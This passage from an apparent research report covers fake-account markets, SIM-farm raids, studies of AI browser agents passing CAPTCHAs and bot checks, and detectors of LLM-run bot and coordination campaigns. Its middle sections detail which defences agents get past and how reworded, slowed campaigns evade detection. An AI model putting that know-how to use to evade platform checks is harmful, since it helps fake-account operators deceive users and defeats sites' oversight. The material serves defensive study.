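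During the study the price of these accounts fell by 30 to 40%. Sellers had found a source of internet phone numbers that cost them almost nothing, and at its peak it accounted for 60 to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google was disabling. In January Google blocked that source. It also limited other known internet phone services, and some Indian and Indonesian mobile carriers, to one account per number. Prices returned to their level before the cheap numbers appeared. In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts. The provider behind about 80% of the earlier accounts was behind only 12% of these, but some sellers had moved to internet phone services that Google had not seen before.

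Google's action raised the price of accounts, but only by reversing an earlier drop, and nothing in the study suggests that accounts became more expensive than they had been at the start. Thomas and colleagues recommended watching prices for early warning that a defence has failed, which seems to me the more natural use of price data.

Google also could not have blocked every carrier that sellers used without blocking honest users. Honest users held 41% of accounts on the worst internet phone service and between 91% and 99% on the other heavily abused carriers.

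Sellers in 2013 advertised phone codes for 10 to 15 cents each in orders of 100,000. The Cambridge average for Meta is 8 cents, which is lower even without adjusting for inflation. The figures come from different sellers and cover different things, but nothing in them suggests that a decade of stronger defences has made phone codes more expensive.

### One number, many accounts

The codes stay cheap partly because a seller can use each phone number more than once. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on price. If a phone number costs K dollars and each account has other costs of c dollars, an account with its own number costs K + c. If a number can support up to m accounts and the seller fills it to that limit, each account costs K/m + c.

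In the Google study, SIM cards cost sellers 14 to 42 cents each, but the cheapest accounts sold for 8.5 cents, so a seller who used a new card for every account would have lost money at that price. With five accounts on a 14-cent card, the card adds less than 3 cents to the cost of each. Using the study's prices, Maleki and colleagues calculated that assuming one number per account overstates the cost of a set of fake accounts by 1.6 to 4.3 times.

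The model also implies that making SIM cards more expensive costs honest users more per account than it costs sellers. If the price of a card rises by $1, an honest user with one account pays the whole dollar, while a seller with five accounts on each card pays 20 cents per account. A cap on accounts per number raises the seller's costs without raising the honest user's. Google's one-account limit was such a cap. But a platform can only count its own accounts, so a seller can still spread the cost of a card over many platforms. Dek described sellers recovering the cost of a card by selling codes for popular platforms, such as Facebook and Telegram, and then profiting from codes for all the others.

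### Action against SIM farms

Governments can go after the phone numbers used to create fake accounts. Many sellers depend on SIM farms, banks of equipment that hold hundreds or thousands of SIM cards and receive texts for all of them. The best-documented raid is Operation SIMCARTEL, which took place mostly in Latvia on 10 October 2025 with support from Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reported seven arrests. Police seized 1,200 SIM devices and 40,000 active cards. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025) puts the number of fake accounts the network supported at more than 49 million.

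That comes to more than 1,200 accounts for every card seized. The real ratio must be lower, since the operators presumably used many other cards before the raid, but the figure still suggests that they reused numbers heavily. Investigators linked the network to 1,700 frauds in Austria and 1,500 in Latvia, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. CyberScoop put the losses at about $5.8 million, or $1,800 a case, and reported customers in more than 80 countries. The frauds that police traced were therefore probably a small part of what the accounts were used for.

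Other raids have been as large or larger. CPO Magazine reported that American authorities seized more than 300 servers and 100,000 active SIM cards in New York in September 2025. Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026) describes searches in Riga in late September 2026, a year after SIMCARTEL, that found about 4,450 active cards. Police believe the cards let customers open anonymous accounts and get around identity checks. That network was about a ninth the size of the earlier one. It may have formed to replace it or have existed all along, but the 2025 arrests did not end the trade in Latvia.

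In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law banning SIM farms. The law had not yet taken effect when the Cambridge team published their results that December, so their average price of 10 cents for a UK number gives a baseline for judging it. Enforcing the ban depends on finding the farms. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports a trial in which the British mobile operator and the National Crime Agency shared intelligence to locate them.

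Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications that used Russian numbers. This is the clearest case of a law removing a product from sale, but it also clearly shows displacement, because sellers operating from Russia went on offering numbers from other countries. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reported in August that open markets for fake accounts had kept growing since December 2024.

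The raids' effect on prices is still unknown. The published Cambridge analysis stops in July 2025, before SIMCARTEL, the New York seizure and the Russian suspension. The index collects prices every day, so a before-and-after comparison should be possible. Until someone publishes one, the best evidence of how shrinking supply affects prices is Google's experience in 2014, when prices returned to their old level and sellers began to find new sources within three months.

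### What a price leaves out

Verification codes sold at the same price can differ widely in how often they work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time and those from another over 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the sellers used virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to spot, or physical SIM cards, which look like any other customer's. At equal prices, a buyer who paid for every attempt would spend over four times as much per working account with the first seller. Some platforms also respond to failed attempts by banning the internet address.

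Two kinds of defence also affect the price in opposite ways. Strict sign-up checks raise it by increasing sellers' costs, while quick removal may lower it by making each account worth less to buyers. Facebook's 8 cents could therefore mean that its sign-up checks are weak, that it removes fake accounts quickly, or both, so price alone can't be used to rank platforms' defences.

Other prices hint at how long accounts survive. A 2022 study that Dek co-wrote found that €10 would buy about 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments on a typical post. At a tenth of a euro cent per like, an account with an 8-cent phone code would have to sell at least 70 likes to cover the code. Either the sellers' accounts last long enough to do dozens of paid jobs, or the sellers get them for less than the index suggests.

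The ready-made identities that scam compounds buy cost roughly a thousand times as much as a Facebook code. They cost more because a code buys only an empty account, and a romance scammer needs one that looks like it belongs to a real person.

These prices may not reflect state-backed influence operations. Dek suspects that they mostly run their own closed infrastructure and outsource only some of the work to open sellers. Sellers' prices and raids on sellers don't affect a government with its own SIM cards, but it still has to get the cards from somewhere.

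## Tests of CAPTCHAs and browser checks against AI agents

Besides verifying a phone number, many sites check that the visitor is a person, either at sign-up or later, when an account's activity looks odd. Ordinary scripts do poorly on these checks because someone has to program a response to each one. An AI agent can look at an unfamiliar page and work out what to click, which might make the checks much easier to pass. Several research teams tested this in 2026.

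### How a site tells people from software

A CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) counts anyone who solves its puzzle as human. The first ones showed distorted text. Once software could read the text, designers moved on to picture grids, sliders and jigsaws, and each design works only until software can solve it. A CAPTCHA also can't distinguish an honest visitor from someone hired to solve puzzles for bots, and businesses known as CAPTCHA farms pay people very little to do this.

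A silent check requires nothing of most visitors. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visit on evidence such as cursor movements, cookies and the device's history, and the site's owner chooses the score below which to turn visitors away. Turnstile, from the web security company Cloudflare, examines the type of device and how the browser runs code, and presents a challenge if either looks suspicious. Some sites instead use proof of work, which Laurie and Clayton examined for email, and make the visitor's computer do a small calculation before the page loads.

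Fingerprinting means recognising software by the technical traces it leaves. A site can see a visitor's internet address and whether it belongs to a home or a data centre. It can also see the opening message of the encrypted connection, which includes a list of supported encryption methods that varies between programs. Once the page loads, the browser reports details such as screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. The site compares all this with known programs and looks for combinations that an ordinary browser would not produce. Silent checks rely heavily on such traces, but a site can also collect and analyse them itself.

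### Twelve tools against nine protected sites

The broadest test of these defences is *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, by a French team (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026). The team set up nine small websites, each with a clock, some text and a short form, and put each behind a different defence or combination of defences. A tool usually counted as getting in only if it got past the defence and submitted the form with a new code that the page generated for each visit.

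Six of the tools used no AI. Three fetched pages without opening a browser, and three drove a real browser from a script. The other six were AI agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. The team made more than 1,400 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026, running most of the agents with more than one model or setting. In the table, an agent counts as getting in if it succeeded with at least one of these.

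| Defence | Tools without AI that got in (of 6) | AI agents that got in (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| A file asking bots to stay out | 5 | 6 |
| A filter on the name a program gives itself | 5 | 6 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 6 | 6 |
| Proof of work | 3 | 6 |
| Silent check (reCAPTCHA v3) | 3 | 5 |
| Silent check (Turnstile) | 0 | 5 |
| CAPTCHA puzzle (Prosopo) | 0 | 3 |
| File, filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare blocking together | 0 | 5 |
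| File, filter, CAPTCHA and proof of work together | 0 | 3 |

OpenClaw got into all nine sites with both models tested. Claude for Chrome got into all nine with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it found the right place to click on the CAPTCHA and then failed to click it. The CAPTCHA was the strongest single defence and kept out half the agents. Combining defences kept out every tool without AI, but no more of the agents than the strongest layer did alone. Proof of work stopped only the three tools that had no browser to run the calculation.

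Some test conditions favoured the tools. The sites ran free or default versions of each product, and many of the visits came from university addresses, which have a good reputation. Fayolle and colleagues think that is why Cloudflare's free blocking let in even the crudest scripts. A campaign on rented servers would probably meet more resistance. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

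### Recognisable, but let in

The agents that got in still left traces. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on the traces from most of 1,370 visits. They then used it to identify the tool behind each remaining visit, with "human" as a possible answer. It was right 60% of the time using only the internet address, 45% using only the opening message of the connection, 93% using only browser details, and 99.3% using everything together. Cloud-based agents were the easiest to recognise because they run on uniform machines in a company's data centre. Agents on a user's own computer share that person's address and often their browser, so only the finer browser details revealed them.

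The evidence needed to stop every agent was therefore available, but the products on the sites either did not collect it or did not act on it. Cloudflare keeps its methods private, so it is hard to say which.

The 99.3% result may not carry over to a real platform. The human visits came from two Linux computers running Chrome and Firefox, while a real platform's visitors include people with old phones, rare browsers and privacy tools. If a platform wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million sign-ups, it would turn away 1,000 people, and data from two computers can't show whether the true rate would be higher or lower. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same tools. Several of them changed noticeably during the four-month study, so a site would have to keep retraining it.

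Some of the agents offer settings meant to hide automation, but these often made detection more likely. BrowserUse's cloud version got past reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's blocking in its normal mode but failed both in its "stealth" mode. Crawl4AI gained access to one site in stealth mode and lost access to two. Such settings tend to change some traces of automation and leave others, creating a mismatch that is rare in real browsers. An operator who turns them on may therefore be easier to catch than one who leaves them off.

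Other teams have found much the same. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, distinguished between six agents, three older crawlers and human visitors with 100% accuracy, though on a single site that they controlled. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, compared seven agents with people on a flight-booking, a shopping and a forum task. Their detector caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's caught one. Wang and colleagues disagree with Fayolle and colleagues about which evidence matters. They found browser details of limited use where several agents shared them, and relied on differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement. Fayolle and colleagues collected no behavioural evidence, so combining the two approaches could probably improve detection.

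It is less certain how long a fingerprint stays useful. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of 14 models was driving an agent, using only its actions on the page and their timing. Their classifier reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of up to 96%. It did little better than guessing when the same models ran in a different agent framework, the software that connects a model to a browser. Training on both frameworks restored most of the accuracy. Models that the classifier had never seen were harder still to identify. A site's operator would therefore know least about software that a campaign had built for itself. Lugoloobi and colleagues also warn that a malicious site could harm honest users by identifying the visiting model and choosing attacks that work on it.

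Fingerprints should be more useful against large campaigns than small ones, because a platform can look for traces that recur across thousands of accounts even if it doesn't know what software produced them. A scammer with a dozen accounts leaves no such pattern.

### Checking the answer and checking the process

A CAPTCHA can also collect evidence while the visitor solves it. *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), a benchmark by Song, Su and colleagues (2026), measured how much difference this makes. It tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, including reading distorted text, dragging a slider into place, clicking icons in order and restoring a scrambled picture. Each model worked in a simulated browser, seeing the page and choosing its next action until it submitted an answer or ran out of time.

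When only the answer counted, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. Four of the eight models read the distorted text perfectly. Clicking icons in order was the hardest task, on which the eight models averaged 21%. Opus 4.6's average fell to 79% when the page had clutter and decoy buttons, and to 62% with harder versions of five of the puzzles.

For eight of the ten puzzle types, Song and colleagues then also checked how the model had reached its answer. Depending on the puzzle, they checked whether a piece had really moved across the screen, whether clicks were unnaturally regular, whether the model kept repeating the same mistake, or whether every move was legal. An answer counted only if it was right and passed these checks.

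| Model | Right answer, eight puzzle types | Right answer and valid process |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 5.0% |

The other three models were below 12% on answers and at or below 2.5% with the process checks. No model got above 45%.

Process checks work better than answer checks against AI agents because a model can solve a puzzle without moving the cursor as a person does. Better vision or reasoning makes a model more likely to answer correctly, but a process check examines many small actions, any of which can show that the user is not human. Developers train models to reach the correct result and have had little reason to train them to imitate human cursor movements. Opus 4.6 put the slider in the right place in 98% of the puzzles but passed only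 10% when the process was also checked. The process checks also changed the ranking of the models, and the one that ranked first on answers alone fell to third.

The checks had less effect on puzzles where a correct solution is likely to satisfy them anyway. On a board puzzle where they mainly required legal moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 88% to 90% and Opus 4.6 from 63% to 60%. On a picture-restoring puzzle with similar rules, though, Opus 4.6 fell from 97% to zero. Scores on single puzzle types are noisy and less reliable than the averages. For example, GPT-5.4 did better on sliders when the page was cluttered than when it was clean.

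Song and colleagues did not test people on the same puzzles, so the benchmark can't show how many honest users the process checks would reject. Someone who has a tremor or navigates by keyboard might well fail a check on mouse movement. The benchmark also doesn't reproduce the full bot detection of a commercial service, which would also use IP addresses and browser fingerprints. Real defences are therefore probably stronger than the simulated ones, at least on sites that pay for them and switch them on.

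### How long a lead lasts

Four months after HLL, a team with the same lead author tested newer models on nine of its puzzle types, all with process checks. In *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 passed 66.7% of attempts with an ordinary agent framework and 80% with a purpose-built one. GPT-5.4 passed 11.1% with the ordinary framework. The puzzle mix differs from June's, so GPT-5.5's results are not directly comparable with the 45% reported then, but the rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was measured within a single test and came from one model update. GPT-5.5 failed 30 of its 90 attempts with the ordinary framework, and in 13 of those the answer was right and only the process checks rejected it.

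The choice of framework, the software around the model, mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.5 scored between 27% and 80% depending on the framework. A low score on a benchmark like HLL therefore partly reflects the software available at the time, which anyone can improve without waiting for a better model.

New puzzles can restore some of the gap between people and AI agents. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) regard conventional CAPTCHAs as largely solved. In November their paper *TuringSpace* introduced 125 new ones that depend on understanding space, such as moving a sofa round a corner. Their tests included models released since the summer. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon solved 57.9%, while people solved 94.1% and took about half a minute per puzzle. More than half of those three models' failures came from misreading the picture.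 Giving a model more time to reason often helped. On one set of the puzzles, GPT-6 Astra rose from 67% at the lowest reasoning setting to 83% at the highest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 30% to 74%.

In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used specialised training to raise an open model's success rate from roughly 30% to over 80% on new puzzles of the types it had trained on, but results on real CAPTCHAs were mixed.

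A gap of 20 points between people and the best model leaves a site little room to block AI agents without also blocking people. The three people in the *TuringSpace* test also wrote the study, and they still failed about one puzzle in 17, so the public would probably do worse. A site could demand more than one correct solution. When Ding and colleagues counted only the puzzles that a player solved in all three versions, GPT-6 Astra fell to 58% and people to 85%. This widened the gap slightly, to 27 points, but a site using that rule would turn away 15% of people.

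The pass rate matters less to a campaign than the consequences of failing. If a site allows retries, a program that passes a quarter of the time needs about four attempts per account, and one that passes two-thirds of the time needs one and a half. GPT-5.5 with the ordinary framework used about 24,000 tokens (the units of text and image by which AI companies charge) per attempt. At one and a half attempts per account and an illustrative $2 to $10 per million tokens, each success would cost between 7 and 36 cents, which is in the same range as a phone code. That would add roughly $700 to $3,600 to the cost of 10,000 accounts for an influence operation, and the cost would be negligible for a romance scammer. CAPTCHA farms limit the cost further, since an operator can hire people if the software becomes more expensive than they are. Puzzles would restrict campaigns much more if each failure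 brought a penalty, such as a blocked address or a wasted phone number, but honest people who fail would face the same penalty.

CAPTCHAs still stop some AI agents outside the laboratory. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) notes a case from an Anthropic cybersecurity report in which a CAPTCHA stumped an agent.

### Agents with permission to be there

Until recently, a site could usually treat automated visitors as unwelcome, apart from a few known programs such as search engines. According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), the whole detection industry rests on the assumption that a visitor is either a human or a bot. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse fit neither category, because they are software but book tables and buy shoes at a real customer's request.

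Some companies block AI agents on purpose. The French trade press reported in October, in *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*, that retailers, airlines and banks were excluding both products. Other blocks are accidental. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch story, describes human-verification requests stopping agents even on the site of Walmart, a partner. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) adds that sites may mistake agents for scrapers, which copy content in bulk.

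A platform that keeps blocking all automation will turn away more and more paying customers, but lifting the block would remove an easy signal of abuse. Even perfect fingerprinting would not resolve this tradeoff, because it can identify a visitor as Claude for Chrome but cannot show whether its user is ordering groceries or opening fake accounts.

One response is for honest agents to identify themselves in a way that others can't fake. The leading proposal is Web Bot Auth, now before the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and registers the other publicly. Its software uses the secret key to sign each request the agent sends to a website. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check that the secret key produced the signature. This works whatever internet address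 the agent connects from. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) compares Web Bot Auth to a passport, and lists Cloudflare, the web platform Vercel and the agent company Browserbase among the firms working on it. Cloudflare already runs a programme that recognises signed agents.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) goes further and proposes that each request also identify the user the agent represents, who could remain anonymous, and include proof of what that user has authorised the agent to do. A site could then give agents different levels of access, for example by letting a subscriber's agent read articles but not post comments.

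When Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents, ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests and the only one that never got past Turnstile. The researchers suspect the cause was something unusual in the information it sent with its requests, but they do not say it was the signature. Agent companies will have little reason to sign requests until sites reward them for it.

A signature proves which company's key signed the request, but not the purpose of the visit. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that it does not prove that an AI model is involved either, since an ordinary script can use the same credentials. A scammer could also sign up for a lawful agent and have it send messages under a valid signature. The platform would then know which company to complain to, and that company could close the scammer's account, much as spammers lost their bank accounts after brand owners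 complained. But campaigns that run open models on their own machines would not sign their requests. To stop them, a site would have to refuse all unsigned automation, which it would first have to recognise by the same fingerprints and process checks as before. Refusing it would also shut out hobbyists, researchers and small companies that had not registered, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* raises the prospect of a two-tier web in which only identified and trusted agents can move freely.

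## Tests of detectors that look for bots by their behaviour

A fake account that gets through sign-up still has to post, follow people or message them, and detectors use those actions as evidence. Classifiers score each account separately, while coordination detection compares many accounts to find groups that act alike. Most published tests come from academics, who can see only public posts and profiles.

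### Scoring one account at a time

To build a classifier, researchers collect accounts already labelled as bots or people and turn each one into a list of numbers, called features. Some features describe the profile, such as the account's age and follower count. Others describe the timing and text of the account's posts, or the network of accounts it follows and replies to. A machine-learning program finds combinations of features that separate the labelled bots from the labelled people, then scores new accounts. Whoever runs the detector chooses the score above which accounts count as bots. A lower cut-off catches more bots but also flags more people.

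The best-known public classifier was Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter. Its early versions calculated over 1,000 features and passed them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each classify an account as a bot or not. The score was the share of trees that classified the account as a bot. Many users misread a score of 70% as a 70% chance that the account was automated, so the developers switched to a scale from 0 to 5. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, put the early versions' AUC at 0.90 to 0.94. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen person, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was often much lower when they trained a classifier on one collection of accounts and tested it on another.

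The way researchers had gathered the accounts explains much of that gap. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) tried to separate bots from people in the collections used to train most Twitter detectors, using only a few yes/no questions. On one of the most popular collections, a single question classified 98% of accounts correctly. Asking whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake" worked because the people in that collection came from an earlier project on natural disasters. The team that built another collection had counted every verified account as human without checking. On that collection, asking only whether Twitter had verified the account came within five percentage points of the best published detector.

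A detector that has learned such quirks works poorly on other collections. Hays and colleagues trained a more powerful program on nine of ten collections and tested it on the tenth, leaving out a different one each time. They averaged its accuracy on bots and on people, so guessing would score about 50%. The program scored between 52% and 57% on six of the ten. It reached 77% or more on only three, which overlapped with the training collections or came from similar methods.

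### Accounts that language models write for

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. The researchers found them by searching for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request and which the operator had failed to filter out. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency and three dubious news sites, whose pop-ups urged visitors to install suspicious software. Botometer rated nearly all of the accounts as human. Each had a plausible mix of posts, replies and reposts, and many posted stolen selfies.

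In the 2024 study *What Does the Bot Say?*, researchers used language models to alter the bot accounts in a standard collection. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.9% and 7.7% for two older detectors, and by 2.3% for a detector built from language models.

Detectors have done worse on accounts that language models run from the start. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older detectors, one of them in three versions, on two collections of accounts. One combined the botnet that Yang and Menczer had found with an equal number of human accounts. The other, BotSim-24, contains bots from a simulation. Median accuracy was 90% on the collection with the real botnet and 63% on BotSim-24, where ten of the 13 versions scored below 70%. One detector still classified 97% of BotSim-24 correctly.

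Their own detector, TRACE-Bot, combines profiles, activity patterns and posts, and also runs the posts through two tools that estimate whether an AI wrote them. It was right 98.5% of the time on the botnet and 97.5% of the time on BotSim-24. When Wang and colleagues used only the profiles, accuracy stayed at 98.5% on the botnet and rose to 99% on BotSim-24. With only the posts, it was about 80% on both. Because the detector did as well or better without data on what the accounts wrote and did, it is probably picking up how researchers built the collections. The human accounts in the botnet collection, for example, came from datasets several years older than the bots. Hays and colleagues' criticism therefore seems to apply to the new collections too.

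This may help explain why published results vary so widely. In their review, Xiong and colleagues cite controlled studies with detection above 98% and others in which up to 29.6% of AI-assisted bots went undetected.

An account's history might be the signal that holds up best as bots' writing improves, since better writing can't make an account older. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared history with text as evidence on 2,432 Twitter accounts. A classifier that used only the account's age, follower counts, profile details and the form of its name reached an AUC of 0.977, against 0.830 for one that used only text. When Katyal made the bots' tweets look more like people's, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, and in a harsher version of the test it fell to 0.466, worse than guessing, while the history classifier's AUC did not change.

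The detector's result could not have changed, because the detector did not use the text. The 0.977 is more useful, but it is probably too high for a platform today. Twitter had verified 46% of the people in the collection but only 1% of the bots, which makes the two groups easy to separate and is nothing like an ordinary mix of users. The bot accounts were also about 1,000 days newer on average than the human accounts. Most accounts in the ChatGPT botnet were more than seven years old, so an age check would have done little against them. An account's history is harder to fake than text, but, as with phone codes, campaigns can buy or steal aged accounts. Katyal accepts that patient operators and stolen accounts would defeat these features.

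### People as detectors

People who read the posts themselves can also misjudge which accounts are bots. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, published in 2024, describes an experiment on a private server running the social network software Mastodon. Participants discussed politics with a mix of other people and AI bots for four days, then said which accounts they thought were bots. The researchers ran three such rounds, each with a different model (GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat and Claude 2), and gave the bots ten personas. Participants were wrong 58% of the time, even though they knew that bots were present.

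The choice of model made little or no difference, although the researchers had expected the smaller Llama-2 to be easier to spot. Apparently a model doesn't need to be very capable to write convincing short political comments, and today's models are far more capable than those tested. The 58% error rate counts both people taken for bots and bots taken for people, so it does not show whether participants were too suspicious or too trusting. It also comes from one small community in which bots were unusually common.

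Human error also affects the software, because people labelled the accounts in most of the datasets that classifiers learn from. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to label accounts they disagree with as bots. Yang and Menczer thought that even experts could not easily recognise the ChatGPT accounts as bots by looking at them one at a time.

### Looking for groups that act alike

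The same accounts were easy to recognise as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet on average, and two of them were roughly 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts in a comparison group interested in AI. They also linked to the same three websites. Coordination detection looks for this kind of pattern and does not need labelled examples of bots.

It starts with an action that independent accounts would rarely share, such as posting the same link within an hour of each other. For every pair of accounts, the detector counts how often this happens and adjusts for how much each account posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, whose tests come next, divide the number of matches c between two accounts by the square root of the product of their numbers of posts, n₁ and n₂:

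strength of tie = c / √(n₁ · n₂)

If two busy news channels publish 1,000 posts each and 50 of them match, their tie has a strength of 0.05. Two campaign channels with 200 posts each and 50 matches have a tie of 0.25. Without this adjustment for the number of posts, large news outlets covering the same events would look the most suspicious. The detector then scores each account by its strongest ties, or joins tied accounts into a network and looks for dense clusters.

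Detectors can also look for accounts created at around the same time. Bellutta and Carley (2023), in *Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis*, collected 541 million tweets about the 2020 US elections, grouped the accounts involved by the day they joined, and compared each day with the weeks on either side. At their medium setting, a day counted as a burst if it had about 22% more new accounts than the average around it, and 112 days in ten years qualified. Accounts from burst days used more similar hashtags, agreed more on mail-in voting and masks, and were more likely to link to unreliable sites. But the share of likely bots was only 1.6 percentage points higher, against an average of about 15%.

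Some bursts clearly had innocent causes. At the strictest setting, 10 of the 51 burst days came just after the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, when many real people join Twitter to talk politics. Bellutta and Carley therefore rule out suspending accounts on this evidence alone. They suggest that platforms use it to start a file on an account, slightly reduce its reach, and go further only as other evidence accumulates.

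### When the text no longer repeats

Coordination detectors were developed when campaigns reused the same text and links, but a language model can word every post differently. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how much that matters by planting AI-written campaigns, each with 5 to 20 invented channels, among a million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran. The researchers posted nothing to Telegram, and all the campaign claims were fictional. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and one to four that pushed the campaign's message. Because the researchers had planted the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels a detector should find, which is almost never true of real data.

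The table gives the AUC of three traditional detectors, first on campaigns whose channels shared the signal that the detector looks for and then on campaigns whose channels did not.

| What the detector compares | Campaign shares the signal | Campaign does not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Same link | Perfect | No better than guessing |
| Matching posting times | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.54 |

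Each detector works only on the kind of campaign it was designed for, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that an operator with a language model can avoid all three signals at no cost. Comparing the wording of posts more loosely did better, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on reworded campaigns that mentioned distinctive names and 0.74 to 0.80 on those that made vaguer claims.

The meaning of the posts was the only signal that kept working. The fifth detector used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings got similar numbers even in different languages. It ranked the campaign channels almost perfectly whenever each published four campaign posts a day, including when half of the channels wrote in English and half in Russian. A campaign can change its wording, but it has to keep pushing the same message.

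However, a campaign can push its message less often. When each channel published one campaign post a day and the claims were vague, the AUC was still 0.94 or 0.87, depending on the style of the posts. But an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel on average where the AUC was 0.94, and usually none where it was 0.87. The others were honest channels that happened to resemble one another.

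Slowing down, unlike rewording, raises a campaign's cost per view. In the cost formula from earlier, dropping from four posts a day to one quadruples the account part of that cost. An influence operation would have to buy more accounts or accept a smaller audience, so detection by meaning works a little like a rate limit, even when it catches no bots. Romance scammers lose nothing by posting less, because their scams do not depend on public posts.

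The invented channels were also fairly easy to detect in some ways. They had only two weeks of history, followed a fixed schedule, and did not react to the detectors. Real operators often use older accounts and change their methods after losing some.

### Why rare bots make for wrong flags

A detector's accuracy in a test can be misleading when bots are rare, because wrongly flagging even a small share of people can produce more wrong flags than right ones. If 20,000 of a million accounts (2%) are bots, a detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the people will flag 18,000 bots and 19,600 people. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the people, it will flag 980 of them.

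Based on its scores on the ChatGPT botnet, the published detector TRACE-Bot caught 225 of 228 bots and wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people (about 1.8%).

| Detector | Bots rightly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 18,000 | 19,600 | 52% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |
| TRACE-Bot's rates on the botnet | 19,700 | 17,200 | 47% |

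A detector that is 98.5% accurate on a collection that is half bots would therefore be wrong about almost half the accounts it flagged on a platform where 2% of accounts are bots. Raising the catch rate hardly helps. In the first row, catching every bot would add 2,000 correct flags, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove 18,620 wrong ones. A test with 228 people can't measure a rate as low as 0.1%, because one wrongly flagged person is already 0.4%.

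Yang and Menczer found that OpenAI's tool for recognising AI-written text could separate the botnet from people fairly well in their balanced dataset. When they applied the same cut-off to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, the tool labelled 815 of them (41%) as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the rest had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the tool gave high scores to messages such as "thank you" and "amen".

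Coordination detectors have the same problem. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's cut-off low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels. At that setting, the detector that compares meanings flagged at most 0.3% of honest channels for the busier campaigns, but 16.6% for the harder of the two quiet ones. That quiet campaign had ten channels among about 195 honest ones, so the detector correctly flagged 8 channels and wrongly flagged roughly 32.

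The wrong flags also fell unevenly, hitting about 30% of the channels that the researchers classed as alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Comparing wording produced a different bias, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels in a test covering the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war. Some of these groups are tiny (there were eight Israeli channels), so the exact rates mean little. The general pattern is easier to trust, because channels that relay the same news agencies or state outlets publish similar things at similar times. In ordinary Telegram data, one in ten forwarded messages is passed on within about two minutes.

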